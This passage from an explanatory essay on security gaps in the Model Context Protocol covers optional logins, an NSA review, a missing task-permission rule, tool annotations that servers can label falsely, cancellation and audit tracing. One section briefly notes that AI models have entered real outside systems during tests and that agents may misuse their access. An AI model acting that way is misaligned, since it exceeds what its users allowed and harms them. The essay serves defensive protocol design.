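A login protects a server's users even if no other server has one, so unlike a shared message format, it doesn't depend on a protocol rule. But a rule could prompt owners to add one if they had never considered it. MCP could make login mandatory to implement, as RFC 3365 did for security in IETF protocols, and let the owner of a public hotel search switch it off. It could also require a login for any tool that spends money or returns personal data. A host can tell when a payment server has never required a token, so it could warn the traveller before using that server.

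### What the NSA found

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency, which also advises organisations on protecting their systems, published a security review of MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) criticises both the specification and the people who implement it.

| Subject | Faults in the specification | Faults in implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity or exchange permissions based on roles | Many have no authentication; others rarely separate permission to read from permission to change or delete |
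| Approval | Can't enforce its own consent principles | Some can't record approvals; servers often gain new abilities without asking users again |
| Tokens | Sets no rules for renewing, revoking or reusing them | Developers fill the gap themselves, sometimes insecurely |
| Audit logs | Gives basic guidance and leaves the requirements open | Many keep no logs, or only minimal operational data |

The NSA concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The measurements of public servers support this conclusion, since many owners skipped an optional login.

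The review cites MCP's November 2025 revision, and parts of the review are now out of date. It criticises a design in which servers send requests to clients, but MCP removed that design, along with sessions, in July 2026. The July revision also added guidance on refresh tokens, which let an agent renew its access without asking the user to log in again. But the login service decides whether to issue them, and authorisation as a whole remains optional.

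The finding on approvals still matters. Suppose the traveller approves a hotel server that only searches for rooms, and a month later the server adds a tool that makes bookings. The host receives the new list of tools, so it can compare it with the approved list and ask for approval again. MCP could require hosts to make this comparison. Comparing lists would not catch a server that changed what a tool did without changing its description.

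### The rule that went missing

Some tool calls take too long for the client to wait. MCP's Tasks extension lets a server return a task identifier straight away, which the client uses later to collect the result. The accepted proposal for the extension required servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it, but the published text doesn't contain that rule.

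*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, traces how this happened. Mindgard compared the two documents and found that the specification repeats three of the proposal's four security points word for word and omits the fourth. The specification lacked that rule from the start, because the same change that added the rule to the proposal also created the specification text without it.

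The maintainers of MCP's conformance tests had noticed the rule but left it out of the tests because the messages alone don't show whether a server checked permission. They excluded another rule, that task identifiers must be hard to guess, for much the same reason, yet that rule is still in the specification. Mindgard therefore thinks the permission rule was left out of the specification by accident, which seems right.

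Mindgard reported the problem to the maintainers on 30 July 2026. Its advisory, *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), came out on 20 August and lists no fix. It is unclear whether the maintainers have since restored the rule.

MCP's core text requires servers that use its login framework to keep data from "unauthorized parties". Mindgard reads that sentence as a rule about checking tokens. A broader reading would cover a stranger who asks for the traveller's booking, but a developer who follows only the Tasks documents would never see the sentence.

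Restoring the sentence wouldn't solve everything. Sessions gave MCP a natural way to tie a task to the client that started it, and the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that MCP lost this when it removed them. According to the proposal itself, published by Model Context Protocol, many servers can't tie tasks to callers. A server without a login can't identify the caller, so it can't check whether the task is theirs. An optional login therefore weakens any later rule that depends on identifying the caller.

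An earlier proposal for tasks had recommended the permission check and called for servers that couldn't perform it to document that. MCP's own Python software kit still shipped without the check. According to Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-52870*, the kit's default code for experimental tasks didn't record who had created each task, so connected clients could read or cancel one another's tasks. Version 1.27.2 fixed this. Correcting a shared kit protects every server that installs the corrected version, and may do so faster than adding a sentence to the specification, but developers who write their own code have only the specification to follow.

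### What tool annotations say

Tool annotations, which arrived in March 2025, are optional labels on an MCP server's tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four that describe risk:

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, could it destroy what was there? | Yes |
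| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. For example, a company can rely on labels from its own servers and skip confirmation for tools that only read data.

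None of the four labels indicates that a tool spends money. A hotel's booking tool adds a reservation and destroys nothing, so its developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. A host that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions would allow a non-refundable booking without confirmation. In March 2026, the maintainers were considering five proposals for new annotations or related features, but none of the proposals' titles refers to payments.

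Many servers don't label any of their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 194 randomly drawn servers from MCP's official directory that worked and offered at least one tool. Of these, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Of the servers' 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels.

Developers, or the software they use, seem to fill in some risk labels automatically, so a label may not reflect anyone's decision. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools on servers that the researchers could reach in July 2026. Of these tools, 52.8% were marked read-only and also had the label about destruction filled in, which means nothing for a tool that changes nothing. Excluding one publisher, the share falls to 26%.

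When tools have no risk labels, a host that follows the cautious defaults will ask the user before running almost any of them, and people stop reading prompts that come too often. A host that ignores the defaults may run a dangerous tool without asking. The server may not ask for confirmation either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), which covers 1,000 repositories of MCP code, estimates that about 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. The estimate is based on a small sample of code that people read themselves, because the automated search had missed most of the destructive tools in that sample.

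Making labels compulsory would give hosts more of them without ensuring that they were true. Developers in a hurry could copy whatever values passed the conformance test, as website owners copied P3P policies. A false label would at least be a false statement by a company that claims to conform. The maintainers themselves recommend controls outside the label for a firm guarantee, such as running a tool without network access.

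### What a stop order stops

If the traveller's plans change during the Vienna booking, the host can send a request to cancel. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server that recognises the task MUST acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, because "the server decides whether and when to honor it". The task can still end as completed.

The client may also delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, and doesn't have to check what happens next. The extension therefore allows a host to tell the traveller that the booking is cancelled while the server goes on to complete it.

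When an A2A agent receives a cancel request, it also only tries to stop the task, and can return an error if the task can't be cancelled. If the hotel group's agent has already passed the booking to the individual hotel, that hotel is working on a separate task with its own identifier. The group's agent therefore has to send a second cancellation, and the traveller's agent can't see whether it did. The proponents in Vienna wanted a shared session layer to solve this problem.

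No protocol can guarantee that a stop order will work, because a hotel may have charged the card a second before the order arrived. But a protocol could call for more than an acknowledgement. An agent that accepts a cancellation could be required to start no new steps, pass the cancellation to every agent it had given work to, and report what had already finished. The duty to pass it on is a strong candidate for a compulsory rule, since one agent that ignores it can keep the cancellation from reaching all the agents further down the chain.

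The traveller can stop the spending more reliably if the payment provider lets them withdraw the agent's permission. The provider can then refuse any later charge, whatever the agents do. This protects only the money, since the hotel might still hold the room and keep the passport number. Stopping charges this way also requires a quick way to revoke permission, which the NSA found missing from MCP's rules on tokens.

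### Following an action back to a person

Under MCP's guidelines, clients should log tool calls for audit. The NSA wants much more detail, including the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a digital fingerprint of the result.

The July 2026 revision helps companies match their records. It specifies how MCP messages carry W3C Trace Context, a standard format for identifiers that follow a request from one system to the next. For the Vienna payment, it could work like this:

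1. The traveller's host generates a random trace identifier and sends it with the payment call.
2. The payment provider writes the identifier in its log, next to the account and the amount.
3. The provider passes the identifier to its bank or processor, which does the same.
4. If the traveller later disputes the charge, each company searches its log for that identifier.

The identifier doesn't name anyone, and the companies can link it to the traveller only if the host has kept a record of whose request it was. This is a useful compromise because they can trace a disputed payment without putting the traveller's name in every message. But they can't trace the payment past the first company that drops the identifier or replaces it with its own, so trace identifiers, like cancellations, work only if every party passes them on.

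Matching logs can still be false. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, points out that a record is "exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it". Siddique promotes an open-source project that checks each tool call inside a sealed part of the processor, which the machine's operator can't read or alter, and produces a signed record. An outsider can then verify which rules the software applied. The record doesn't show that the rules were good, and it doesn't yet cover what the tool did. For a hotel booking, signed receipts from the hotel and the payment processor, as in AP2, would settle most disputes more simply.

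The July revision also deprecated a feature called Logging, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. Servers used it to send diagnostic messages to clients, so the change doesn't affect companies' own audit logs.

### Good messages from a badly behaved agent

AI models have entered real outside systems during tests. A rule about message format wouldn't prevent that, because an agent can send valid MCP requests while doing something nobody wanted. It could log in correctly, label its tools accurately and still book the wrong hotel, or use its access for a purpose the traveller didn't intend.

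Protocol rules are most useful when the receiver can refuse a request that breaks them, and weaker when it has to rely on what the sender reports.

| Measure | What the receiving side can do | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Refuse a request without a valid token | That the agent uses its access as its principal wants |
| Task permission | Refuse a request for someone else's task | That the right person controls the login |
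| Tool annotation | Treat every tool from an unknown server as dangerous | That a label saying otherwise is true |
| Cancellation | Refuse charges after the traveller withdraws permission | That the other agents stop their remaining work |
| Trace identifier | Refuse a request that has none | That each company keeps complete and honest logs |

Refusing a request works on badly behaved agents as well as careless ones. A payment provider, for example, can refuse to take more than 400 euros without knowing why an agent asked for more. The provider can set this limit by itself, and a protocol helps mainly by giving the limit a common format.

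### Repairing early or late

MCP's revisions show how slowly a correction can spread. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and found 89.4% of them on the March 2025 revision, although MCP had published two newer ones. MCP added the rule that a server must check whether a token is meant for it in June 2025, so most of these services were using a version without that rule. The figure may overstate the delay, because a server that supports several versions answers with the one the caller proposes, so the result depends partly on which version Censys proposed.

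In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) also warns that older servers may not have kept up. The number of installations to repair is growing quickly. Anthropic reported in July that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had quadrupled during the year. Mindgard estimated that restoring the rule on task permissions would take one paragraph in the summer of 2026, but eighteen months later would require coordinated corrections across four software kits and every gateway vendor.

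Early rules can also go wrong. In March 2025 MCP recommended dynamic client registration, which lets any client sign itself up with a login service automatically. This suited MCP because its servers receive connections from clients not registered in advance. Zhou and colleagues later found that 1,118 of 2,428 servers with OAuth advertised it, and that 96.6% of the servers they tested implemented it with flaws. The maintainers made it a fallback in November 2025 and deprecated it in July 2026, but they still have to keep it for older login services. If they had required it from the start, they would have more such services to support.

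Dynamic registration was an established part of OAuth before MCP existed, so borrowing a mature component doesn't guarantee a good rule, though it does lower the risk of a bad one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes six changes to authorisation in the July revision and finds that all of them apply ideas long used in OAuth and related standards. Nobody has comparable experience with risk labels for AI tools, which is a good reason to leave them optional for now.

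A rule can last longer if it states what a server must achieve and leaves the method open. For example, a rule that a server must check whether the caller may see the task would still have applied after the removal of sessions.

The maintainers are tightening one rule gradually, in a reasonable way. When a traveller logs in, the login service SHOULD include its own identity in its response. Clients already MUST check that identity if it is present, and the maintainers tell developers in the specification to expect a later revision to make sending it compulsory. They could tighten the rule on permission checks for tasks sooner, since a server that knows its callers can add the check on its own. Passing on cancellations and trace identifiers needs the gradual approach, because many companies have to change their software before it works.

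Model Context Protocol's release schedule now limits how fast a core rule can change. Its maintainers plan two revisions a year and normally accept no new features in the two and a half months before each one. A proposal that isn't ready by then waits for the next release, six months later.
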